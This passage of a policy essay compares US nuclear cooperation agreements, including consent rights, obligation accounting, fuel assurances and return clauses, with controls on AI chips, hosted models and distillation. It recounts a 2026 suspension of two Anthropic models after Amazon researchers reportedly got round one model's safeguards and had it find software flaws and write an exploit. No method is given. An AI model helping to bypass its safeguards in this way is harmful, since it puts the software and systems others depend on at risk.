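With case-by-case consent, the recipient must ask the supplier before each shipment or reprocessing campaign. This lets the supplier take account of a new government or a regional crisis, but it makes planning difficult for the recipient, which may spend billions on a plant and then be refused permission to use it. Advance consent covers a class of later acts. The British agreement, for instance, permits enrichment of supplied uranium up to 20 percent and reprocessing at listed facilities. Enrichment above 20 percent requires the two governments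 to agree on further conditions, and they must begin consultations within 40 days of a request.

Japan moved from case-by-case requests to advance consent. Kerr and Nikitin report that the earliest subsequent arrangement, in August 1978, concerned a Japanese request to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Japan kept making such requests for ten years, until the agreement that took effect in 1988 gave it 30 years' advance consent to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. A separate arrangement that October did the same for shipping the plutonium back to Japan by sea. Both were controversial, but Congress did not block the agreement.

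Advance consent let Japan accumulate plutonium faster than it could use it. Japan expected to burn the plutonium in its reactors, but its fast-reactor programme failed and few of its ordinary reactors were adapted for plutonium fuel. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes, most of it still in Britain and France. The IAEA assumes 8 kilograms per weapon, so that would be enough for more than 5,000 weapons. Japan has kept the material under safeguards, and there is no evidence of diversion. But case-by-case decisions would have given the United States regular opportunities to ask what each shipment was for.

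**India's** 2008 agreement gives it advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, provided it first builds a new national reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. An arrangement signed on 30 July 2010 sets out the procedures for two such plants and lets American officials inspect their physical security. A third plant would need a new arrangement, which would have to go to Congress. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that only Japan and the Euratom states had previously received advance consent.

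NTI also describes a weakness that safeguards on the new plants cannot remove. If India fuels civil reactors with plutonium from imported uranium, it can devote more of its own plutonium to weapons, even when all the American-supplied material is accounted for. The effect has been limited so far because no American vendor has built a power reactor in India since the agreement.

**South Korea** has a procedure for seeking consent to enrich or reprocess at home. It has long wanted to treat its growing stock of spent fuel by pyroprocessing, which separates plutonium together with other elements. The United States regards this as a form of reprocessing. The 2015 agreement permits the first step at listed facilities. It also gives advance permission to ship spent fuel abroad for reprocessing, though South Korea had no plans to do so at the time.

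For the remaining steps and for enrichment, the agreement established a standing High-Level Bilateral Commission, as President Obama described it to Congress. World Nuclear News' *US and South Korea launch new commission* (2016) reported its formal launch in Washington in March 2016. South Korea may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only to below 20 percent, and only after consultations through the commission and a written arrangement. The administration assessed that the agreement "contains pathways" to a "possible" American decision to grant advance consent, according to the Arms Control Association.

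Politicians sometimes describe such a path as if it were permission. In an opening statement in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement with the Republic of Korea* (2015), the speaker presented the agreement as providing the ability to enrich to 20 percent, and asked how the Korean terms would affect talks with Saudi Arabia. The 2026 Saudi agreement also makes enrichment depend on a joint study and written consent, according to the Arms Control Association's review.

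South Korea has since come closer to a decision. In a joint fact sheet of 14 November 2025, the United States supported "the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, consistent with the existing agreement and subject to US law. The two governments have been discussing how to carry this out. The fact sheet is a political commitment and does not replace the written arrangement. The United States also endorsed South Korean nuclear-powered submarines there, but Seoul could not fuel them with uranium covered by the 2015 agreement, which excludes military uses.

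### How obligations follow the material

Consent rights need a rule for mixtures, because fuel from several countries passes through the same plants. Nuclear traders call material "obligated" when a supplier's conditions apply to it. Australia, a large uranium exporter, publishes the usual rule in *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, from its Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Under this rule, if a given proportion of a mixture is Australian-obligated, the same proportion of the output from processing or irradiation is too.

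American obligations can be worked out in the same way. Suppose a large reactor discharges 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1 percent of it plutonium, and that 30 percent of the original fuel carried American obligations:

Plutonium produced = 20,000 kg × 1% = 200 kg

American-obligated plutonium = 200 kg × 30% = 60 kg

The owner needs American consent to separate those 60 kilograms, enough for about seven weapons. Nobody has to identify the "American" plutonium atoms, which would be impossible. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares the system to a bank, whose depositors expect the right balance rather than the same banknotes. If the reactor itself came from the United States, all 200 kilograms would be obligated, whatever the American share of the fuel.

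The same uranium can carry obligations to several countries. *Nuclear Material* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a hypothetical batch that was mined in Australia, converted in Canada, enriched in Europe and made into fuel in Japan. By the time it reached an American utility, it could carry obligations to all four. Any one of them could then block reprocessing by refusing consent.

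The United States tracks foreign obligations on nuclear material in a national database. *Obligations Accounting* (Hembree and Myers, 2013) lists production in reactors among the events that add to a partner's balance. At the end of 2012, American facilities held 156 tonnes of plutonium with Canadian obligations, 109 with Euratom obligations and 54 with Australian obligations. These figures overlap, so their sum counts some plutonium twice. Although American reactors had made this plutonium, its foreign obligations ruled out military use.

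Because the system tracks quantities, two companies can exchange obligations without moving any uranium. GAO counted 817 such exchanges between October 2003 and November 2015, nearly all by commercial plants that wanted to meet customers' orders or avoid transport. Both sides must report the same figures to the database, but some plants showed negative balances for long periods because they had exchanged more of a material than they had in stock. GAO warned that these negative balances could put the United States in breach of its agreements.

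Obligations also spread as material moves through the fuel cycle. By 2015, most of the low-enriched uranium in the United States had foreign obligations. The Department of Energy could not use the obligated uranium to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of nuclear weapons, so it had to conserve its remaining unobligated stock.

### Re-export and resale

American export law gives the government something close to a consent right over chips. Under the Export Administration Regulations, sending a controlled chip from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and handing it to a new user in the same country is an in-country transfer. Either may require a licence. A data-centre owner in Abu Dhabi who wants to sell used Nvidia servers to a company in Malaysia may therefore need a licence from the Commerce Department.

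These rules cover chips that have never been in the United States. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but the regulations apply because the factories use American technology. This is called the foreign direct product rule, and it works much like consent rights over plutonium from an American-supplied reactor. The two systems treat mixed goods differently. A foreign product generally falls under the export regulations if more than 25 percent of its value is controlled American content, though the threshold is lower for some destinations, and for certain goods any controlled American content is enough. Under the 25 percent threshold, a product with 30 percent American content is covered in full, and one with 20 percent may not be covered at all. Nuclear accounting is proportional, so if 20 percent of the fuel is American, 20 percent of the plutonium is obligated.

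The supplier also has a weaker legal basis for controlling chips. A Section 123 recipient has agreed to ask for US consent before it passes anything on, whereas the United States claims authority over a foreign chip owner whose government may have promised nothing. It can fine the owner or cut off further supplies, but it cannot count on local courts to help.

The re-export rules generally do not treat renting out chips over a network as a transfer. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a licence might be needed if a cloud company knew that a customer from China or another embargoed country would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

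Consent rights over what the chips produce, such as model weights, are even rarer. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have covered the weights of some very large models trained abroad on American chips. The January 2026 rule on sales to China comes closest to the Section 123 consent right over plutonium produced in supplied equipment, because it restricts transferring model weights trained on the chips. No published framework with a Gulf state contains such a restriction.

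For hosted models, resale terms serve the same purpose as a retransfer clause. Malta's subscribers may not sell or share their accounts, and business customers generally may not resell access without the provider's approval. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by entities from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Nuclear retransfer clauses protect against material leaving the recipient's control, and Anthropic's rule addresses a similar danger that arises when another party owns the customer.

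### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset, to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. It alters the model's form or content, and the supplier's control over it depends on where the weights are. If the supplier offers fine-tuning on its own servers, it can check the customer's data, test the altered model and withdraw it, and the customer never receives the new weights. This resembles advance consent for work at a listed plant, except that the supplier owns the plant.

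If the customer holds the weights, only a licence restricts what it may do with them, and many licences restrict very little. K2 Think, the reasoning model that G42 helped release in 2025, builds on a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had published that model under a standard open licence, so K2 Think's developers in Abu Dhabi didn't need permission to alter it or publish the result.

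### Distillation as the counterpart of reprocessing

Distillation is the closest parallel to reprocessing. In both cases the customer takes something produced by normal use of the supplied technology and extracts a product that makes it less dependent on the supplier. Plutonium from spent fuel can replace some imported uranium, and a model trained on the supplier's outputs can replace some of the hosted service. Both products can also serve purposes that the supplier would refuse to support.

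AI providers usually ban customers from using outputs to train competing models, but the main American providers allow some forms of distillation, much as the United States allows some reprocessing. OpenAI's business terms have let customers train models that classify data, provided they keep those models to themselves. Since October 2024, OpenAI has also let customers train its smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones, with both remaining on its servers. Meta changed its licence for the Llama models in July 2024 to allow training on their outputs, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. This rule is a simple kind of obligation tracking, since the label passes to the derived model.

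Providers published their first substantial figures on unauthorised distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation, in a memorandum to the House select committee on China.

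These figures come from companies with a commercial interest, and they measure traffic rather than what the accused companies gained. MiniMax's share was more than 80 times DeepSeek's, but MiniMax did not necessarily learn 80 times as much. The accused companies were also not recipients under an AI access deal. Anthropic did not offer its service in China, so the cases are more like smuggling than like a partner reprocessing without consent. No provider has publicly accused a partner government of distillation.

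### Where the parallel breaks down

Reprocessing uses up the spent fuel, so if a recipient does it secretly, inspectors can find that fuel assemblies are missing from the storage pond. Distillation leaves the original model unchanged, even after 16 million exchanges. The American nuclear database also relies on matching reports from both sides. An AI provider may have a record of the answers it sent, but it has no report from the other side about what happened to them.

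Even a provider with full records could not calculate its share of the new model. In the reactor example, 30 percent of the fuel led to 30 percent of the plutonium, because plutonium is much the same whichever fuel it comes from. Training data does not contribute so evenly. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues trained an existing Qwen model on 1,000 worked examples from a Google model, and its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15. Google's examples were a minute fraction of everything the model had learned from, but the improvement after training on them made up nearly half of the final score. Neither fraction is obviously the right basis for a consent right.

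Derivation can be detected, at least under favourable conditions. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text, which contains a hidden statistical pattern, picks up traces of that pattern. These could be detected with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. This could help a provider prove that a customer had trained a model on its outputs, if the provider had watermarked them and could examine the model. It would not show how much of the model's ability came from those outputs. It might also implicate innocent developers, because people post AI-written text online and other companies collect it for training. If obligations followed every such trace, they would soon apply to almost every new model, as foreign obligations came to apply to most American low-enriched uranium. Unlike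 with uranium, there would be no ledger to show how much each supplier could claim.

The bans on distillation are also private contract terms. Section 131 expressly excludes "purely private" arrangements from its procedure, and the distillation bans have no comparable one. A customer can try to negotiate an exception, but the provider does not have to answer by a deadline, give reasons or apply a public test such as timely warning. The provider can refuse because the new model would be dangerous or to gain a commercial advantage, a motive the Emirati nuclear agreement does not allow the United States. The usual wording forbids competing models, even a harmless one for a national language, but may allow an internal classifier whatever the customer uses it for.

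If a customer passes an AI model's answers to a university, which then trains its own model on them, the provider can close the customer's account and perhaps sue for damages. The provider has a much weaker claim against the university, which never accepted the terms. Copyright may not help either, because the large providers generally assign their rights in the answers to the customer, and American law does not protect text without a human author. Nuclear suppliers avoid this problem by requiring consent for the transfer, so they can refuse until the new holder's government has accepted the same conditions.

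## Assurances of supply

A recipient that accepts limits on its conduct wants to know that deliveries will continue. Section 123 agreements and export licences permit deliveries but do not require them. A contract obliges a vendor to deliver at a set time and price, but usually excuses the vendor if its own government forbids the delivery.

A supply assurance is meant to keep supply going when it might otherwise be cut off. The supplier's government can promise not to interfere, or other suppliers can agree to step in. The recipient can also build up a stock. A government's promise is easy to make, but a later government can break it.

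### The closed order book of 1974

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency with three enrichment plants, enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the Soviet bloc. In 1973 it began requiring customers to commit about eight years before the first delivery. Utilities were ordering many reactors and hurried to reserve capacity. By mid-1974 orders exceeded what the plants could produce, and in July the Commission stopped signing new contracts. It offered some foreign customers only conditional contracts, which depended on whether American reactors would start burning recycled plutonium and so need less enriched uranium.

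The affected countries had done nothing wrong, and their Section 123 agreements still permitted them to buy American fuel, but no seller would promise to deliver it. Brazil, one of these countries, signed an agreement with West Germany in June 1975 that included enrichment and reprocessing technology. Urenco and Eurodif, two European enrichment groups that were already planning their own plants, now found customers more easily, and the United States never regained its near-monopoly.

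### Tarapur

India had a much stronger promise. Under a 30-year agreement signed in 1963, General Electric built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and the United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the reactors needed. India agreed to use only American fuel in them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 overrode that commitment. It gave existing customers about two years to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and India refused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission split evenly over one shipment in April 1978, and President Carter approved it himself. In May 1980 the commissioners unanimously rejected two more shipments totaling about 38 tonnes.

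Carter overruled them again. As Kerr and Nikitin explain, Congress has 60 days to object to such a decision. The House voted 298 to 98 against the shipments, but the Senate supported Carter 48 to 46. Carter won because both houses had to object, though later shipments would clearly face the same fight.

India maintained that it would no longer need American consent to reprocess the spent fuel from Tarapur if the United States stopped supplying fuel. The United States disagreed. In 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi settled the matter by letting France take over as supplier, with safeguards still in place. France delivered fuel until the original agreement expired in 1993, by which time France too required comprehensive safeguards. China then supplied some fuel, followed by Russia.

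The reactors kept running only because other suppliers were willing to help. The United States had kept its 30-year promise for about 17 years.

### The promises to India in 2007

India negotiated its next agreement with Tarapur in mind. Article 5 of the text, completed in 2007, records an American commitment to reliable fuel supply. The United States would support India in building a strategic fuel reserve that could last for the lifetime of its reactors, and would join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA. If supplies were still interrupted, the two governments would convene friendly supplier countries, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. The article also mentions "corrective measures" that India may take to keep its reactors running, but does not define them.

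These are unusually detailed assurances, but American law and policy weakened them. When President Bush sent the agreement to Congress in September 2008, he said the fuel assurances were political commitments that the agreement did not make legally binding. The Hyde Act, which Congress passed in 2006 to allow nuclear trade with India, states as policy that any fuel reserve should match reasonable operating needs. It also states that the United States should not help other countries continue supplying India if American exports end under American law, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to call in France and Russia.

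The reserve was controversial because fuel supply is also a means of pressure. With enough fuel for 40 years, India could test another weapon without worrying about fuel for its power stations. A reserve that covers only a few refuellings protects India against a commercial dispute or a short political quarrel, but not against a long cutoff after a test. India has since reduced its dependence on American promises by buying uranium from several countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada.

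### Fuel banks

Other reserves are meant to reassure many countries at once, so that they have less reason to build enrichment plants. The Department of Energy created the American Assured Fuel Supply by diluting 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons stocks. It sold some of the resulting reactor-grade uranium to pay for the work and had about 230 tonnes left when it declared the reserve available in 2011. Buyers pay the market price and qualify only if they face a supply disruption that the market cannot resolve. Exports from the reserve, like those of any other American fuel, need a Section 123 agreement and a licence, so the reserve offers little protection against a change in American policy.

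The IAEA's fuel bank gives states a source of fuel that does not depend on one supplier's government. The agency owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Öskemen, Kazakhstan, where the first deliveries arrived in 2019. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates and other donors contributed about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, backed by the investor Warren Buffett. A state can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot obtain fuel commercially or from another government. The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, have no unresolved safeguards issue before the IAEA's board, and pay in advance. It does not have to renounce enrichment.

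Ninety tonnes would fill the core of one large reactor or provide about three refuellings, enough for four and a half years at 18 months each. But the bank stores uranium as a chemical compound, not as finished fuel. A recipient still needs a manufacturer that can make fuel assemblies for its type of reactor, and the bank cannot order one to do so.

Both reserves contain uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, far below weapons grade. Reactors use up the fuel, so a state that receives one load will need another, and the emergency supplier can then set conditions again.

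### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking and other dangerous work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, Anthropic had by then given organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, including some that ran power, water and health services.

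The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes it as an export control directive barring access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both affected models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

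The order was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June. The letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied to foreigners of every nationality.

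According to the essay, the department probably lacked this power. A user of a hosted model does not receive its weights, and the Bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The legal doubts did not help customers in the meantime, because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and Anthropic obeyed it at once.

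### The reasons on each side

According to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, the letter cited an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use and did not mention cybersecurity. Officials elsewhere gave as a reason that researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

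The officials also complained about Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's science and technology council, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that he had declined, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details beyond a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

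In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, did not have to approve it.

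Anthropic's case was mainly technical. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the work, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could also write the exploit. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

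Anthropic has the better published evidence on the technical point, because it named the models and the tasks, while the officials who claimed a wider breach published no demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and a government might reasonably worry about a company that responds slowly to a warning, even if the warning turns out to be minor. Neither side has published a full record of the calls, so outsiders cannot tell how slowly Anthropic responded.

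### The end of the suspension

The government restored access in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations, which Anthropic described as American. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to more of its partners, including foreign ones.

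Fable 5 returned with a new filter. According to Anthropic, in more than 99 percent of cases the filter blocks the technique that Amazon reported, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. A foreign customer that had built Fable 5 into its software therefore got back a somewhat different service, on terms that Anthropic and the US government had settled between them.

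The withdrawal was also conditional. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for model releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not specify what would count as a breach, and the letter does not provide for notice or an appeal.

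Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now knew the Bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for new releases. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI had already delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it only to a small group of approved partners.

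### Responses abroad

The order reached American allies just before the G7 summit in Évian, France. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the European Commission accepted the need to control dangerous models but objected to discrimination against trusted partners. The EU had been preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals, but membership would not have exempted it from the order.

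Accounts conflict on whether Britain sought an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government lobbied for one and that Washington gave it "zero chance". But a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* on the Russian technology site vc.ru.

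Britain had closer ties to the supplier than most countries, but they gave it no right to continued access. It had a memorandum with Anthropic and a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

At the summit, officials from several countries talked with Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the restrictions. The Straits Times' sources said the partners might be countries or companies. Such a scheme would have helped in June, but it would still be only a permission, since the government that draws up the list can also remove names from it.

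Europeans disagreed about what to do next. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some researchers wanted massive joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Fortune (2026) reports a proposal for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The suspension also gave new urgency to an existing policy. The European Commission had published a package of measures on cloud computing, AI and chips on 3 June, before Anthropic released the models.

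### What a contract can promise

The suspension showed that an ordinary AI contract gives the customer little protection. Under most contracts, customers usually get credits for a short technical failure and may be able to terminate after a long one, but Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that 18 days falls between the two. The firm recommends separate terms for a shutdown ordered by a government, including prompt notice, lower fees and help moving to another model.

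These terms would compensate a ministry or help it to leave, but they would not keep the model running. A company cannot promise to disobey its own government, but it can promise to challenge an order in court. In April 2025, more than a year before the suspension, Microsoft promised to do this if ordered to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write the commitment into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary.

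Microsoft's plan, like the assurances to India, includes a reserve and a group of substitutes, but it covers cloud software rather than the weights of frontier models. Anthropic's commitments to the US government, which ended the Fable 5 suspension, contain nothing similar, and Lutnick's letter gave customers no protection. AI contracts signed since then may go further, but the parties seldom publish them.

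### How long a recipient can hold out

A power reactor typically runs for 12 to 24 months before it needs new fuel, and the owner then replaces only about a third of the core. With one extra reload in storage, the reactor can run for another full cycle. At Tarapur, this left years to negotiate.

The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, and users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost the service the evening it was issued. By contrast, a reactor that refuels every 18 months needs a delivery about once in 550 days, so an 18-day fuel embargo would have about a 3 percent chance of falling on the delivery date. Even then, an operator with a reload in storage would not have to change its plans.

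| What the supplier stops | What the recipient can still use | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | The fuel in the core and any in store | Usually 1 to 2 years, plus a cycle for each stored reload |
| Hosted access | Work already done with the model | Access ends within minutes or hours |
| Chips | Those already installed, with any model the owner can obtain | Several years, with growing disadvantage |
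| Model weights | The existing copy | As long as the owner has suitable chips |

The comparison makes the supply of hosted AI look less reliable than it was in the June case, because Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8. An older model is an adequate substitute for many office tasks. But a power company that used Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its systems may find that only the newest model is good enough, since attackers will use the best they can get.

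A sudden cut-off can also disrupt software that the customer did not know depended on the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search for hidden connections to the two models, such as programs that automatically switch to the latest version.

### Possible reserves for AI

The simplest reserve would be a copy of the model's weights in escrow, held by a neutral party that would release them if the service stopped. A fuel bank can supply one reload and keep the rest, but an escrow agent cannot ration the weights or get them back after releasing them. A release in June would have put Fable 5 beyond American control when the US government thought it most dangerous. The government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards, and a customer with the weights could have removed those safeguards altogether.

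The supplier's government would therefore probably forbid such an escrow in advance or reserve a veto over the release. A reserve subject to a veto would protect customers if the company failed, but not against a repeat of the June order. A less capable model would be a safer reserve. Suppliers could test a version about a year old for dangerous abilities and then deposit it, much as the fuel banks stock only low-enriched uranium. A hospital or tax office could keep working with it, though it would offer less help against the newest cyberattacks.

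**Local hosting** does not guarantee continued access. The June order applied to users based on their nationality, so it would have covered a French ministry even if Anthropic's servers had been in Paris. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) also concludes that data centres on French soil might give France leverage in negotiations but would not prevent a shutdown of American services. For the same reason, the Emirates could lose access to OpenAI's models despite hosting Stargate UAE.

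A local company that owns its chips is in a better position after a cut-off, because it keeps its computing power and can load a different model if one is available. The chips also carry the greater proliferation risk, because they can train new models as well as run existing ones.

A supplier could keep encrypted weights on secure hardware in the recipient's country and issue a key that works for, say, six months before it needs renewal. The key would give the recipient something like a reactor's fuel load. If the supplier's government forbade further supply, the recipient would have up to six months to negotiate or find a substitute before the supplier regained control. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a Center for a New American Security study by Aarne, Fist and Withers, discusses renewable operating licences for chips, which could serve a similar purpose.

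This delay would also protect a recipient that was misusing the model. The supplier could not stop an attack in progress until the key expired, and the recipient would have months to try to break into the hardware and copy the weights. Suppliers might accept this for an older model, or for a version with its most dangerous abilities removed, but probably not for Mythos 5.

**A second provider** adds the least risk if both providers host their models, because the recipient receives no weights or chips. A company can also often redirect simple AI requests in a day, though complex systems take longer because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. Changing nuclear fuel suppliers can take much longer. Ukraine tested its first American fuel assemblies in a Soviet-designed reactor in 2005 and stopped buying Russian fuel only in 2022.

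Using two American providers would protect a customer if one went bankrupt or the customer fell out with it, but would not protect it well against American policy, because the Commerce Department can restrict both at once. To be independent of Washington, the customer needs a provider elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, or a model with published weights that it runs itself. Many of the strongest such models are Chinese. A state that relied on a Chinese model could keep its copy whatever the United States or China decided, but no supplier would watch for misuse, and American partners might object, as they did to G42's Huawei equipment.

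The Emirates solved the equivalent problem for its reactors in 2012, when its nuclear company signed fuel contracts with six suppliers from several countries, including Russia, France and the United States. The contracts did not weaken its ban on enrichment, because none of the suppliers gave it the means to make fuel. An AI customer can also spread its hosted access among several countries, if it accepts a less capable model whenever the best one is American and unavailable.

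## Termination and the right to demand return

If a recipient breaks its promises, the supplier can stop further deliveries, but the recipient keeps what it has already received. Section 123 therefore requires agreements to include a right of return, which lets the United States demand supplied goods back. Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act separately ends future exports.

### Triggers for return and for an export ban

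*Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Nephew 2020) lists the 1954 requirements beside the present ones, and only the present ones include a right of return. In the early years, the United States often had a simpler claim to the fuel it supplied, because it leased uranium to countries such as Turkey and still owned it.

The U.S. Code requires a clause letting the United States demand return if the partner country detonates a nuclear explosive device, or terminates or abrogates an agreement providing for IAEA safeguards. Like the consent right over reprocessing, the right of return covers both American goods and material produced with them. Unlike the ban on explosive use, it does not cover sensitive nuclear technology, presumably because nobody can give back knowledge. Agreements with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states do not need the clause.

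Outsiders can recognise both triggers fairly easily. Seismographs detect nuclear explosions, and a government that ends safeguards has to announce it or turn inspectors away. The clause that the statute requires does not cover lesser violations, so it would not apply if inspectors caught a state diverting plutonium but the state kept its safeguards agreement. Some agreements go further than the statute. Japan's, in force since 1988, also allows a party to demand return after a material violation of a safeguards agreement.

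Section 129 covers more kinds of conduct, but it applies only after the President finds that the conduct has occurred. The table shows how the two provisions treat a state without recognised nuclear weapons.

| Conduct since March 1978 | Section 129 ends exports | Section 123a requires a right of return |
|---|---|---|
| Detonating a nuclear device | Yes | Yes |
| Terminating or abrogating IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes |
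| Materially violating a safeguards agreement | Yes | No |
| Nuclear work of direct significance for making a weapon, without enough progress toward stopping | Yes | No |
| Materially violating the cooperation agreement with the United States | Yes | No |
| Helping another non-nuclear-weapon state toward a weapon, without enough progress toward stopping | Yes | No |
| Agreeing to transfer reprocessing technology to such a state, with some exceptions | Yes | No |

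The President can waive the export ban on the same grounds that let him exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements. Under the U.S. Code, the waiver cannot take effect until Congress has been in continuous session for 60 days, during which it can enact a resolution against the waiver. A second ban, added in 2005, covers state sponsors of terrorism. To waive this ban, the President must certify that the waiver will not increase the risk of the country acquiring nuclear weapons. He must also meet one of four other conditions, such as showing that the waiver serves a vital American security interest.

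A state that starts to enrich its own uranium for fuel may escape both provisions, unless it has promised the United States not to enrich. Nephew proposed a new sanctions regime for countries that pursue enrichment or reprocessing after concluding a Section 123 agreement. He preferred this to insisting on permanent bans, which a recipient could later revoke.

### The return clause in the Indian agreement

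Article 14 of India's 2008 agreement gives each government a right to demand its goods back from the other. Either may terminate the agreement by giving a year's written notice with reasons. The two then consult, and the government that gave notice may stop cooperating before the year is over if it decides they cannot reach an acceptable settlement. Once cooperation has stopped, it may demand the return of its goods, but only on or before the date the agreement ends.

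The article does not mention nuclear tests. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that the right arises once a government has given notice of termination and stopped cooperating, whatever its reason. The grounds are therefore wider than the two in the statute, but the article adds a time limit. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Issues in US-India Nuclear Cooperation*, no other Section 123 agreement limits the right in this way. The limit should matter little to a government that acts promptly, because the United States can demand return on the same day it gives notice of termination, as the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2007) pointed out.

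India's main protections apply after a government demands the return of its goods. The two governments must consult again, giving special consideration to keeping the reactors running. The government demanding return must pay fair market value for the goods before it removes them, plus the costs that the removal causes. Japan's agreement also provides for market value, but not for these costs, which could be large. If they include replacement electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, losing a 1,000-megawatt reactor would add about $1.2 million a day. The governments must also agree on the quantity, the method of return and the amount of compensation, so India could delay a removal for a long time by disputing the compensation.

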